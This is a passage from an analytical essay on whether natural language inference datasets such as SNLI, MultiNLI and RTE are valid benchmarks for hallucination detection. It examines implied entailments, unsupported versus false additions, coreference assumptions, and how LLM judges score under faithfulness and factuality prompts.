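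To build a dataset of such cases, Havaldar and colleagues took 10,000 examples, including the exchange between Diane and Sophie, from four existing collections on indirect answers and social norms. The language model Gemini-Pro turned each example into a premise with an implied entailment, then altered the entailment to produce an explicit, a neutral and a contradictory hypothesis, which gave 40,000 pairs. The six authors checked 200 of the pairs, with three people on each, and the majority agreed with the intended label for 93.5 percent of them.

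They then trained a classifier to tell implied entailments from explicit ones. It was 97.3 percent accurate on their own data, and they ran it on four older NLI datasets. Separately, they trained a standard three-label NLI model on each of the older datasets and tested whether it recognised the two kinds of entailment in the new dataset. ANLI and WANLI, the last two rows below, are newer datasets. Workers wrote ANLI's hypotheses to fool existing models, and people and a language model created WANLI's pairs together.

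| Dataset | Estimated share implied | Accuracy on explicit entailments after training on it | Accuracy on implied entailments after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 9.33% | 94.3% | 50.0% |
| MultiNLI | 3.68% | 96.5% | 52.8% |
| ANLI | 15.66% | 98.3% | 71.4% |
| WANLI | 5.48% | 90.5% | 52.5% |

On these figures, more than nine in ten SNLI entailments would be explicit, so premise 2 holds fairly well. The first reason for caution is that the paper is unclear about what the percentages are out of. The main text describes running the classifier on the entailed pairs, but an appendix gives the result as a percentage of the whole test set. Only about a third of SNLI and MultiNLI pairs are entailments, so if the appendix is right, the share of entailments that are implied would be three times as high, about 28 percent for SNLI and 11 percent for MultiNLI.

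The classifier also makes errors. Two of the authors checked 80 of its verdicts on the older datasets, half of them "implied" and half "explicit", and on average agreed with 92 percent. When one category is rare, even a low error rate in the common one can greatly change the rare category's share. If 8 percent of the verdicts of each kind were wrong, the true figure for SNLI would be nearly 16 percent instead of 9.

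Havaldar and colleagues interpret the accuracies near 50 percent as random guessing, but a model guessing among three labels would normally score about a third. The low scores could also arise because models trained on SNLI or MultiNLI have seen few implied entailments and have learned a stricter standard for entailment than the new dataset uses. The high scores on explicit entailments suggest that unfamiliar subject matter is not the main problem, though some of the explicit hypotheses are very easy because they nearly repeat the premise.

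Jayaweera and colleagues studied the same question by giving a model background knowledge it might be missing. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to label SNLI pairs, first directly and then with a common-sense sentence that the model had generated for the pair. In one pair, the premise describes a woman with "a very big grin" and the hypothesis is that she has been shot. The useful common-sense knowledge here is that people who have been shot do not usually grin.

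The model recognised 86.3 percent of the entailments without the extra sentence and 93.5 percent with it. So without this reminder of how the world works, it rejected about one in seven of the pairs that would count as faithful in a relabelled benchmark, and the reminder recovered about half of them. Some of the rest may be ordinary mistakes. But the reminder also lowered accuracy on neutral pairs from 95.8 to 73.9 percent. Llama-3.1-70B, an older model, recognised 96.0 percent of entailments without the reminder but only 57.1 percent of neutral pairs. Part of a model's apparent skill at detecting hallucinations on such data may therefore come from being about as strict as the annotators.

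### What a strict reader would reject

Readers who hold strictly to the source would still count most entailed hypotheses as faithful. They would accept paraphrases, more general descriptions ("animals" for "dogs"), hypotheses that leave something out, and arithmetic on figures in the text. They would reject entailments that need a fact about the world, like the green jacket, and those that are only very likely, like the standing women. Some explicit entailments would also fail, such as "men" for "males", which looks like a paraphrase but adds that the males are adults. Strict readers would disagree about implicatures.

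Detectors differ on the same point, because the people who write their prompts do. Three recent prompts for language models that judge faithfulness show the range:

- *Averaging Bias* (2026) accepts only claims that the source directly supports or trivially entails, rules out "unsupported inferences", and tells the model to answer "not faithful" when in doubt.
- *FaithLens* (2025) does not require explicit support, as long as the document strongly implies the statement.
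- *WinSyn* (2026) counts common knowledge as supported, and gives half credit to a claim if the retrieved passages contain related evidence that doesn't fully confirm it.

A model should reject "Women standing" with the first prompt but could well accept it with the second. Its score on relabelled pairs would then change even though its ability stayed the same.

The benchmarks can be defended on the grounds that ordinary readers accept these inferences too. Hardly anyone would complain about a summary that called adult-sounding soccer players "men", and a detector that flagged it would annoy its users. AIS also leaves room for inferences that are not quite certain, because it refers to a hearer with "a chosen level of confidence". Language models seem to accept such inferences as well. When Ding and colleagues tested several as detectors, the models mostly classified out-dependent sentences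 as faithful, perhaps without detecting that they had used knowledge from outside the document.

The reply is convincing for inferences that practically every reader makes, and captions of everyday scenes mostly require only those. It is weaker where readers' knowledge differs, and weaker still in medicine or finance, where a user may need to trace every claim to the document. Mistakes of this kind also bias scores in one direction, because they penalise strict detectors for false alarms but never penalise lenient ones. The size of the penalty depends on which reading of Havaldar and colleagues' estimate is right. On a balanced set of SNLI pairs, a detector that rejected every implied entailment and made no other mistakes would be about 95 percent accurate on the lower reading and 86 percent on the higher.

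## Neutral hypotheses and unsupported claims

Premise 3 of the argument for the two-way mapping is that the source text does not fully support any hypothesis that annotators labelled as something other than entailment. Neutral pairs make up about half of the hallucinated items in a balanced sample of SNLI or MultiNLI, and for these pairs the annotators' loose standard supports the mapping. SNLI workers could use everyday facts about the world as well as the source text, so a neutral label means that the two together don't settle whether the hypothesis is true, and the source text alone can't settle it either. Allowing outside knowledge led to some unsupported hypotheses being labelled entailment, but it also kept supported ones out of the neutral class, apart from mistakes and some pairs on which annotators split.

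Neutral hypotheses are therefore nearly always unsupported. It is less clear whether they resemble the claims language models add to a source, and whether the label "hallucinated" implies that they are false.

### What neutral hypotheses add

A hypothesis can be neutral because it says more than the premise, or because it is about something else. MacCartney and Manning (2009), in *An extended model of natural logic*, give exact terms for the difference. Natural logic is a way of drawing inferences from the wording of sentences without first translating them into formal notation. MacCartney and Manning compare two words by the things they apply to, and two sentences by the possible situations in which they are true. Leaving aside expressions that apply to everything or nothing, exactly seven relations are possible:

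| Relation of *x* to *y* | Definition | Example | NLI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Both apply to the same things | couch, sofa | Entailment |
| Forward entailment | Every *x* is a *y*, but not the reverse | crow, bird | Entailment |
| Reverse entailment | Every *y* is an *x*, but not the reverse | European, French | Neutral |
| Negation | Everything is one or the other, never both | human, nonhuman | Contradiction |
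| Alternation | Nothing is both, and some things are neither | cat, dog | Contradiction |
| Cover | Everything is at least one, and some things are both | animal, nonhuman | Neutral |
| Independence | None of the above | hungry, hippo | Neutral |

*Learning Distributed Word Representations for Natural Logic Reasoning* (2014) gives a more natural example of independence, "turtle" and "pet". Some turtles are pets, but others are wild, and some pets are dogs. "At least four" and "at most six" are an example of cover, because every number satisfies at least one of them and five satisfies both. Workers writing captions would seldom produce such a pair, so nearly all neutral hypotheses should be cases of reverse entailment or independence.

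Adding a detail normally produces reverse entailment. "Sing off-key" is more specific than "sing", and "convertible" is more specific than "car". The SNLI hypothesis "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" also adds details, since puppies are a kind of dog and the stick is extra, but strictly it is independent of its premise because it leaves out the field. Puppies could be chasing a stick along a beach, which would make the hypothesis true and the premise false. "Two puppies are running through a field to catch a stick" would be reverse entailment.

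MacCartney and Manning's method reaches the same result through small edits. Changing "dogs" to "puppies" or inserting "to catch a stick" gives reverse entailment, while deleting "through a field" gives forward entailment. When edits in opposite directions are combined, five of the seven relations remain possible, and MacCartney and Manning's software treats all such cases as independence. A single relation between whole sentences therefore puts the sentence about puppies in the same class as a sentence on an unrelated subject.

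Comparing the sentences part by part is more informative. In *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment*, Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo (2026) sort the things a hypothesis mentions, along with their attributes, into four groups: equivalent to or more general than something in the premise, opposed to it, more specific than it, or unrelated to it. The last two groups point to a neutral label. Their classifier, which uses these groups and some statistical measures, was 83 percent accurate on SICK, an older NLI dataset, and 96 percent on a version without neutral pairs. Choosing among three labels is harder than choosing between two, but the gap suggests that neutral pairs cause many of the errors.

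Examples from several datasets show how varied the additions are:

- **A detail.** The premise is "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella", and the hypothesis puts her in a fairy costume and calls her happy.
- **A stronger claim.** In *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022), a small test set about negation, "She promised not to help him" is neutral given that she didn't promise to help him. She may have promised nothing at all.
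- **A cause or purpose.** The puppies are running *to catch a stick*. MultiNLI's lacto-vegetarian explains that he or she enjoys cheese too much to give up dairy.
- **A separate fact.** MacCartney and Manning class "skiing" and "talking" as independent. If a caption says that a man is skiing, he may or may not also be talking.

In *Not another Negation Benchmark*, one test for entailment is whether the hypothesis sounds highly redundant when stated straight after the premise. "She didn't promise to help him. In fact, she promised not to" is not redundant, because the second sentence adds new information.

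### Which additions language models make

The first two kinds are common errors in generated text. A BBC article about asylum seekers refers only to "Mr Juncker", but a machine-written summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". In MacCartney and Manning's terms this is reverse entailment, like the fairy costume. Summaries also strengthen claims. A summary can say that all patients improved when the source says only that some did, leaving open whether the rest improved too.

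The promise example, like "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", is extrinsic by the usual definition but intrinsic by Maynez and colleagues' older definition. The older definition fits better, because a summary saying she promised not to help would misrepresent the source rather than add to it.

Generated text can also add causes and separate facts, for instance when an assistant gives a reason for a resignation that the article leaves unexplained. But many SNLI examples are hard to imagine as the output of a summarizer or assistant. One premise is "An older and younger man smiling", and its neutral hypothesis has two men "smiling and laughing at the cats playing on the floor". Nothing in the premise would lead a model summarizing it to mention cats. The worker added them because the instructions asked for something that might be true, and inventing a specific detail is an easy way to comply.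 Juncker's title has a different origin, since it presumably appeared many times in the model's training data.

Neutral pairs can therefore test different things. In the cats example, a detector only has to identify that cats are missing from the premise. In the Juncker example, it must also avoid using its background knowledge to count a true claim as supported by the article.

### Unsupported and false

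The article doesn't support the title, but the title was correct. Valjakka and colleagues define two functions, *y*_faith for faithfulness and *y*_fact for factual correctness. Each equals 1 if an answer is hallucinated by that standard and 0 otherwise. When the reference text neither supports nor contradicts a claim, *y*_faith is always 1, but *y*_fact is 1 only if the claim is false and "verifiable", meaning specific, such as a name, date or number. A vague or evasive answer therefore isn't hallucinated by the factual standard, though it may be useless.

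If the reference text is correct, any answer that fails the second standard also fails the first, because a correct text cannot support a false claim. The two functions then disagree only when an answer fails the first standard but passes the second. This happens when the answer goes beyond the reference but everything it adds is either true or too vague to check.

An NLI pair can be treated as an answer with the single claim *h* and the premise *P* as its reference. The labels then give:

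| NLI label | What it means | *y*_faith | *y*_fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | *P* ⊨ *h* | 0 | 0, if the premise is true |
| Neutral | *P* ⊭ *h* and *P* ⊭ ¬*h* | 1 | 1 if *h* is specific and false, otherwise 0 |
| Contradiction | *P* ⊨ ¬*h* | 1 | 1 |

The two-way mapping reproduces the *y*_faith column exactly. It reproduces the *y*_fact column only if every neutral hypothesis is a specific falsehood.

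### Measuring the difference

Valjakka and colleagues tested how much this matters in question answering. They had three small open-weight models each answer the same 300 questions from three public datasets, one of them designed to elicit common misconceptions. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, comparing each with the dataset's short reference answer and consulting Wikipedia or a web search if that was not enough. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed on 90.3 percent. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.81.

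They then compared these human labels with those of an entailment classifier whose training data included SNLI and MultiNLI. The classifier took the reference answer as the premise and the model's answer as the hypothesis, and any answer with an entailment probability below one half counted as hallucinated. Its kappa with the human labels was between 0.03 and 0.05 for the three models' answers, which is barely better than chance. False alarms made up 98 to 99 percent of its errors. In total it flagged 468 of the 499 answers the annotator considered correct and missed 6 of the 401 hallucinated ones, so it did about as well as a detector that flagged everything.

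The format of the test explains part of this result. Many reference answers are bare names, and the single word "Melbourne" does not entail any sentence about the River Yarra, even a correct one that adds nothing. The classifier's scores were also more informative than its verdicts. Kappa rose to between 0.22 and 0.40 when the researchers lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01, a value they chose using the human labels.

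Language models used as judges provide a cleaner comparison because the same model can apply either standard. The first prompt defined a hallucination as any claim the reference answer contradicts or does not support, and barred the judge from using outside knowledge. The second limited hallucinations to contradictions and specific falsehoods, and did not count a detail as hallucinated just because it was missing from the reference. The table shows four of the seven judges. The kappas are ranges over the three sets of answers, and the errors are totals for all 900 answers, measured against the human labels for factual correctness.

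| Judge | Kappa, first prompt | Kappa, second prompt | False alarms, first → second | Misses, first → second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23–0.37 | 0.22–0.47 | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 |

Agreement improved for every judge except Llama-3-8B, an old and small model, which went from flagging too much to flagging too little. The second prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, so Valjakka and colleagues tested whether the extra guidance explained the improvement by giving GPT-5-mini short and long versions of both definitions. Changing the definition raised kappa from 0.41 to 0.71 with short prompts and from 0.31 to 0.74 with long ones. Adding a decision tree to the faithfulness prompt lowered kappa,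 which makes sense if the tree made the judge apply that definition more consistently.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both among the strongest models of early 2026, yet with the first prompt GPT-5.4 raised more than four times as many false alarms as Claude. "False alarm" here means a mistake about factual correctness, but the prompt asked about faithfulness. Judged on faithfulness, many of GPT-5.4's flags were probably right, and Claude probably let unsupported additions through. Valjakka and colleagues did not collect human labels for faithfulness, so how many is unknown. But a benchmark that counts neutral as hallucinated could well reverse the ranking of the two models.

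A further experiment tested directly whether additions cause the false alarms. Another language model took answers that both annotators had accepted as correct and cut each one down to its core, only by deleting words. For example, it reduced an answer about J. D. Salinger's most famous novel to the title, removing the publication date and a description of the plot. After human checks, 138 pairs of original and shortened answers remained, averaging 48 and 16 words respectively. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 52.9 percent of the original answers and 23.2 percent of the shortened ones. Forty-five answers went from flagged to accepted, and four went the other way. Additions therefore account for more than half of the false alarms in this sample, but not all.

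### True additions in summaries

Researchers had noticed the same problem in summarization some years earlier. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, from which the Juncker example comes, collected 800 summaries of BBC articles written by BART, a leading summarization model at the time. They checked each of the 2,838 names, dates, places and numbers in these summaries, first against the article and then, if the article did not support it, against the web:

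- 1,921 (68 percent) followed from the article;
- 441 (16 percent) did not follow from it but were correct;
- 421 (15 percent) did not follow from it and counted as incorrect;
- 55 (2 percent) misused something in the article.

About half of the pure additions were true. The real share may be higher, because Cao and colleagues counted an addition as incorrect if they could find nothing to confirm or refute it.

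This seems to conflict with Maynez and colleagues' finding that over 90 percent of extrinsic hallucinations in summaries of BBC articles were wrong. One reason for the difference is that Maynez and colleagues judged the factuality of whole summaries, and one false detail makes a summary false, however many true ones accompany it. According to Cao and colleagues, Maynez's annotators also often marked an entire summary as hallucinated if it failed to capture the article's meaning. The summaries also came from different models. The share of additions that are true evidently depends heavily on the system and the method of counting, so it would be unwise to apply either figure to current models.

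When Cao and colleagues tried to detect the two kinds of error automatically, a crude check of whether a name or number appears anywhere in the article was 92.9 percent accurate at finding unsupported ones, but only 81.3 percent accurate at separating correct from incorrect ones. Their own detector also used how likely a language model was to fill in the missing name, both from the rest of the summary alone and after reading the article as well. This hardly helped with the first task (93.1 percent) but raised accuracy on the second to 91.0 percent. Comparing an answer with its source is nearly enough to tell whether it is supported, but telling whether it is true also takes some knowledge of the world.

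Models' knowledge of the world can also bias their judgments of whether a document supports a claim. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, built a benchmark of 1,336 summaries by inserting short descriptions after names. A summary that mentions Belfast might add that it is "a city of the United Kingdom", which is true but not in the article, or "a city in America", which is neither true nor in the article. Models had to classify each summary as having no hallucination, a factual one or a non-factual one. GPT-4o's best F1, averaged over the three classes, was 0.50, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. The true additions lowered scores most, and Qi and colleagues attribute this to bias from the models' own knowledge. Newer models may do better, but the result agrees with Ding and colleagues' observation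 that models tend to accept statements that combine the document with outside facts.

Neutral pairs from SNLI can't reveal this weakness. A model has no background knowledge about whether the dogs in a particular photograph were puppies, so such knowledge can't lead it to accept the claim. A detector could flag every such hypothesis and still accept Juncker's title.

### Is a true addition an error?

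Whether an unsupported claim is a fault depends on what the answer is for. Maynez and colleagues, who introduced the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", did not regard every hallucination as a fault. They reported no consensus on whether a summary must stay within its document, and thought additions were acceptable if they were factual and improved the summary. Cao and colleagues agreed, since adding Mr Juncker's title, for example, helps readers who have forgotten who he is.

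The case for strictness is that many users want to know what a particular document says. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants the terms of that contract, and including a clause that most such contracts contain is a serious error if this one doesn't. In such tasks, a neutral claim is hallucinated by definition, so the two-way mapping gives the right label. Valjakka and colleagues say that faithfulness is often the intended standard for summarization and retrieval-augmented generation, and that they are not criticising it in general. They object to benchmarks that aim to measure factual correctness but use labels that measure support. This objection doesn't apply to HalluMix, which aims to measure support.

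Rawte and colleagues' objection that a lack of entailment may only mean a lack of evidence applies more strongly to some uses of a source text than to others. In their main example, a language model writes that US President Barack Obama has ruled out sending troops to Ukraine, and a search then retrieves a White House transcript in which Joe Biden rules this out. They report that standard entailment models struggle to recognise this as a contradiction. The transcript doesn't deny that Obama made such a statement, and a reader needs to know who was president during the war to see the mistake, so a neutral verdict would be weak evidence about whether the claim is true.

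How to label an unsupported claim depends on whether the text was the model's source or only evidence that someone found later. If a user gives a model a report to summarise, the summary should rely only on that report, so a claim the report does not support is unfaithful. If a model answers from memory and a checker then searches the web, the search may have missed the supporting evidence. HalluMix presents its items as the first case, with the premise standing in for passages the model had been given. On that reading, Rawte and colleagues' objection does not affect the labels, but it is a good reason not to use scores on such items to choose a detector for checking answers from memory against search results.

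### No record of the truth

For most neutral SNLI pairs, the data cannot show whether the hypothesis is true. Bowman and colleagues did not use the photographs at any stage, so that the text alone would determine each label. The right photograph might show whether a costume was a fairy's, though not always why a dog was running, but a relabelled benchmark contains only the sentences. The problem is more extreme in MultiNLI's fiction genre, where the characters are invented and there is nothing outside the text to check a hypothesis against.

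A label that means "false" would therefore need a rule for claims that no one can check, and the two human studies above used opposite rules. Cao and colleagues counted such claims as non-factual, while Valjakka and colleagues called a claim hallucinated only if there was evidence that it was false. If the neutral pairs in SNLI, about a third of the dataset, were labeled without the photographs, nearly all of them would count as hallucinated under the first rule and almost none under the second.

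A detector's score on these pairs also cannot measure its ability to recognise false statements. Suppose a detector can see the photographs and always judges correctly what is true. In a sample that is half faithful, a quarter neutral and a quarter contradiction, with the last two labelled hallucinated, the detector will accept any neutral items that happen to be true, and the benchmark will count those answers as errors. If a share *t* of the neutral items are true, its accuracy is 1 − *t*/4. With *t* at one half, it would score 87.5 percent, lower than a detector that knew nothing about the photographs but noticed every addition to the captions. Nobody has recorded *t*, but "unsupported" would be an accurate name for the neutral items whatever its value.

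## Contradiction and the assumption of a shared situation

Premise 3 holds for every genuine contradiction, because a source text that shows an answer to be false cannot also support it. But few pairs labeled contradiction in SNLI are contradictions in strict logic. For example, a caption about two dogs running through a field conflicts with one about pets sitting on a couch only if the pets are those two dogs.

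Two expressions corefer when they refer to the same person, thing or event. *Argument-Centric Causal Intervention Method for Mitigating Bias in Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution* (2025) distinguishes an event's trigger, the word that signals the event, from its arguments, such as the participants, time and place. Two sentences with the trigger "sank" may describe the same sinking or two different ones, and the arguments help show which.

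### When two sentences conflict

In strict logic, two sentences contradict each other if no possible world makes both true. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) argues that this standard is too narrow to be useful. It instead counts two sentences as contradictory if they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously" and involve the same event. For example, a sentence in which Sally sells a boat to John contradicts one in which John sells a boat to Sally, although each could have sold a boat to the other. The paper's annotators also assumed that compatible noun phrases corefer unless there was clear evidence against it, so "a woman" in one sentence is normally taken to be the same woman as in the other.

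The assumption that a text and its hypothesis describe the same situation sometimes fails. One text says that Pluto's moon is about 25 miles in diameter, and its hypothesis says that Titan's diameter is 5,100 kilometres. Software that looks for mismatched numbers will report a contradiction unless it also checks whether both figures describe the same moon. De Marneffe and colleagues therefore added a filter that removed pairs unlikely to describe the same event. On one RTE development set, the filter raised their system's precision at finding contradictions from 55.1 to 61.9 percent and lowered its recall from 32.9 to 31.7 percent.

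The filter still missed some cases. In one, a bombing near Beiji killed five Iraqi soldiers on a Friday, and gunmen near Adhaim killed three on a Saturday. Such attacks were so common that these were almost certainly separate events. But a sentence saying that President Kennedy was assassinated in Texas conflicts with one saying that he was murdered in Washington, because he could die only once. The wording alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart; a reader also has to know how often such events happen.

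### The boat, the sandwich and the city

Bowman and colleagues faced the same problem when they designed SNLI and explained it with three sentence pairs. The first has the premise "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and the hypothesis "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean". The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same sinking, and neutral if they may describe different ones.

A dataset could adopt either reading as a general rule, but both cause problems. Bowman and colleagues argue that if annotators never assume a shared event, only broad universal claims will contradict each other. This slightly exaggerates the problem, since the Kennedy pair conflicts under either rule, but most everyday contradictions would disappear. If annotators always assume a shared event, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because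 one event cannot be both a court appointment and a lunch.

In the third pair, "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" if "the city" means New York. If it could be some other city, the pair is neutral.

A definition from Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Reverse-engineering NLI*, helps to show where the two rules part. On the reading they designed to fit SNLI, a premise *a* contradicts a hypothesis *b* if

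◇*a* ∧ □(*a* → ¬*b*).

The first part means that *a* is true in at least one possible situation. Blanck and colleagues include it because a photograph of a scene proves that the scene is possible. The second part means that *b* is false in every possible situation where *a* is true. Blanck and colleagues leave open what counts as a situation, and the label of the boat pair depends on this choice. If a situation is a whole world, it can contain both sinkings, so the pair is neutral. If a situation is a single event, no situation fits both sentences, so the pair is a contradiction, and the sandwich pair becomes a contradiction too.

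### Photo captions and genre prompts

SNLI addressed this by tying both sentences to one photograph, so a dog in one caption was normally the dog in the other. Given "A dog is lying in the grass", a worker could assume that this dog was the most prominent thing in the photo and very likely the only dog. Bowman and colleagues thought this had "greatly mitigated" the problem but not completely solved it.

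Without that context, annotators can label seemingly contradictory sentences as neutral, as happened in SICK, the older NLI dataset. Its sentences also came from captions, but nobody told the annotators so. *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference* (Kalouli, Buis and colleagues, 2019) reports that a sentence about a woman carrying a bag and one about a woman not carrying a bag were labelled neutral.

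The photograph creates a different difficulty because a false caption can be about different things from the true one. In a mild form of the sandwich problem, SNLI labels "dog in pool" a contradiction of "A young boy in a field of flowers carrying a ball". Kalouli and colleagues consider this a mistake because nothing in one caption corefers with anything in the other. The label is understandable under SNLI's instructions, though, since "dog in pool" would be a strange description of the photo of the boy.

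Explicit instructions did not prevent such labels either. Kalouli and colleagues had 12 graduate students relabel 224 SICK pairs in both directions, with three students on each judgment. The students were told to imagine the first sentence as a caption, and to assume that two sentences about a man in red pants concerned the same man. They still labelled a pair about two fighting sumo wrestlers and a man on a water toy a contradiction, because "the subjects and activities are completely different". But one student labelled a girl getting a tattoo on her hand and a girl having one removed from it neutral, because both could happen at once. Kalouli and colleagues recommend telling annotators explicitly that sentences can contradict each other only if they corefer. SNLI and MultiNLI have no such rule. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), which adopts their convention for Hebrew,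 traces it to the photo-caption task.

Because MultiNLI has no photographs, its non-fiction prompt asked for sentences about "the situation or event in the line". Williams and colleagues saw no reason to expect this to work for texts as abstract as government documents. After trial runs and discussions with the annotators, they were surprised to find that it did. Individual votes matched the gold label 88.7 percent of the time, compared with 89.0 percent in SNLI.

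High average agreement can hide a minority of difficult pairs. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) studied 400 MultiNLI pairs for which only three of the original five votes agreed. They attributed the disagreement to coreference alone in about 12 percent of these pairs. In one, the premise mentions Jahangir's wife, Nur Jahan, and her father, "who served as Mughal Prime Minister". The hypothesis is that Jahangir held that post. This is a contradiction if both sentences are about the same prime minister, but the two men could have held the post at different times. Among 100 later annotators, 45 chose neutral, 31 contradiction and 24 entailment.

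### What the two-way mapping does to these pairs

After relabelling, the boat pair counts as hallucinated whether it was first labelled neutral or contradiction, but the New York pair counts as hallucinated if it was labelled neutral and faithful if it was labelled entailment.

| Premise and hypothesis | Assumption | NLI label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boat sank in the Pacific / in the Atlantic | Same sinking | Contradiction | Hallucinated |
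| | Perhaps two sinkings | Neutral | Hallucinated |
| A tourist visited New York / the city | Same place | Entailment | Faithful |
| | Perhaps another city | Neutral | Hallucinated |

This is an advantage of the mapping. No label won a majority of the 100 annotators for the pair about Jahangir, but 76 of them chose a label that becomes "hallucinated". De Marneffe and colleagues similarly wrote in 2008 that entailment avoids the problem of different events, because a hypothesis with unsupported content is not entailed whichever event it describes. That is correct for the boat example but not for the New York one, where the hypothesis is supported only if "the city" refers back to the premise.

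The mapping also makes it irrelevant whether a contradiction could be explained away. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) asked 13 language models to invent explanations that would make apparent contradictions compatible. In one MultiNLI pair, the football semifinals are set, but "they" were unable to disclose when the dates would be set. Both statements could be true if the organisers had promised their sponsors not to announce the dates yet. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on 62.6 percent of 195 pairs, as judged by another model. The rate for MultiNLI as a whole may be lower, because these pairs came from an unusually contentious set in which 100 annotators never agreed unanimously on contradiction. A benchmark that measures support can still label all of these pairs the same way, because the invented explanations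 are not in the source text.

Coreference matters for the faithful label only when the hypothesis refers back to something. "There are animals outdoors" follows from the caption about two dogs, whether or not it refers to those dogs. But a hypothesis that mentions "the city", "the man" or "they" may follow only if those words refer to something in the premise. Pronouns occur in 68 percent of MultiNLI's development pairs and 34 percent of SNLI's, although many of them do not link the two sentences. In WNLI, resolving a pronoun is the whole task. With a single short source text, the usual assumption that both texts describe the same situation is reasonable, since someone who reads about a visit to New York and then about "the city" will normally think of New York.

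### Several documents, several events

The assumption is much less safe in retrieval-augmented generation, where the source may contain passages about different events. Suppose a search returns one report of a boat sinking in the Pacific and another of a boat sinking in the Atlantic, and the answer is "The boat sank in the Atlantic." The answer is faithful if the user asked about the second boat, but contradicts the source if the user asked about the first. The label of the boat example can now change, as it did for the New York pair, and a detector given only the passages and the answer cannot determine which label is right.

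One could call an answer faithful if any passage supports it. This gives every item a definite label, but it lets an answer mix details from different events. Suppose the Pacific report adds that everyone on board survived, while the Atlantic report does not mention survivors. In the answer "The boat sank in the Atlantic. Everyone on board survived", the Atlantic report supports the first sentence and the Pacific report supports the second, but the whole answer describes neither event. HaluMap's support score takes the best match for each segment of the answer, so it could accept this one. Its contradiction score takes the highest score for any pair of segments, so it could flag a correct answer about the Atlantic boat because of the Pacific report.

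Deciding whether two sentences describe the same event often requires context from outside them. *Pairwise Representation Learning for Event Coreference* (2020) found pairs in which neither sentence contained the evidence needed to match the events. In other pairs, a reader had to match "9:27 a.m." with "this morning" or know where one place lay in relation to another. Splitting and shuffling a document, as HalluMix does, can remove such context. Emery and colleagues found that the two detectors that check an answer sentence by sentence caught nearly all hallucinated summaries but also tended to flag faithful ones. They suggest this happens because isolating sentences breaks the coreference chains between them.

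HalluMix's NLI items hardly test whether a detector confuses one event with another. HalluMix adds the ten unrelated passages only to faithful items, so a hallucinated NLI item has only its own premise as context. No passage about a different boat can lead a detector to accept a false claim about the boat in the premise. The added passages do make some faithful items less clear. If another passage also mentions a man, "the man" in the hypothesis may not be the man in the premise. HalluMix still labels these items "faithful".

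Even passages about the same event can disagree. De Marneffe and colleagues collected 131 contradictions from news, Wikipedia and other real texts, and the most common type was mismatched numbers (29 percent). They attribute such contradictions mainly to information that changes as an event unfolds, such as a rising death toll, and to parties with different views. After an explosion in Qana, for example, one text reported that more than 50 civilians were killed, while a second reported 28 confirmed dead so far. If a search retrieves both, one passage supports an answer of 28 and the other contradicts it. The two-way mapping has no rule for this, because each NLI pair has one premise and one label.

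### Denials and additions

Merging neutral and contradiction also loses information when the source text is a single sentence. An answer can deny what the source states or add something the source leaves open, and a single recall figure does not show which of these errors a detector misses.

Let *q* be the share of hallucinated items that are denials, and let *r*_d and *r*_a be a detector's recall on denials and additions. Its overall recall is then

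*r* = *q* · *r*_d + (1 − *q*) · *r*_a.

If denials and additions are equally common and overall recall is 0.9, the detector may miss a fifth of one kind and none of the other, or anything in between. Emery and colleagues report accuracy for each source dataset but not for neutral and contradiction separately. Bespoke-Minicheck-7B, for instance, was right on 92.1 percent of the snli-hard items, but that figure does not show whether its mistakes were missed denials, missed additions or false alarms.

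The difference matters when choosing a detector. If a leaflet says that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy and a summary calls it safe, the detector has to find a conflict with a particular sentence. If the leaflet does not mention pregnancy, it has to establish that no sentence supports the claim. Users who welcome true additions, such as Mr Juncker's title, still need a detector that catches contradictions, and they can't identify one from a score that merges contradictions with unsupported claims.

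Keeping the original NLI labels would recover much but not all of the distinction between denials and additions. Some SNLI contradictions, like the dog in the pool, don't deny anything in the premise and would be additions in a summary. If a detector is better at noticing a change of subject than a conflict, its recall on SNLI's contradictions would therefore overstate how well it finds denials.

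## Non-entailment in RTE and WNLI

RTE and WNLI, as GLUE distributes them, have a single negative label, non-entailment, which covers every hypothesis that does not follow from its premise and doesn't distinguish the reasons. In RTE, a non-entailed hypothesis usually adds something that is not in the premise and sometimes conflicts with it. In WNLI, it usually replaces a pronoun from the premise with the wrong person or thing.

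### Where RTE's pairs came from

RTE began in 2005 as a competition run by PASCAL, a European research network. The organisers had noticed that different kinds of language software face the same inference problem. A question-answering system has to check that a passage supports its answer, and a program that summarises several articles has to recognise when one sentence repeats another. The organisers wanted one test that would be useful for all such software.

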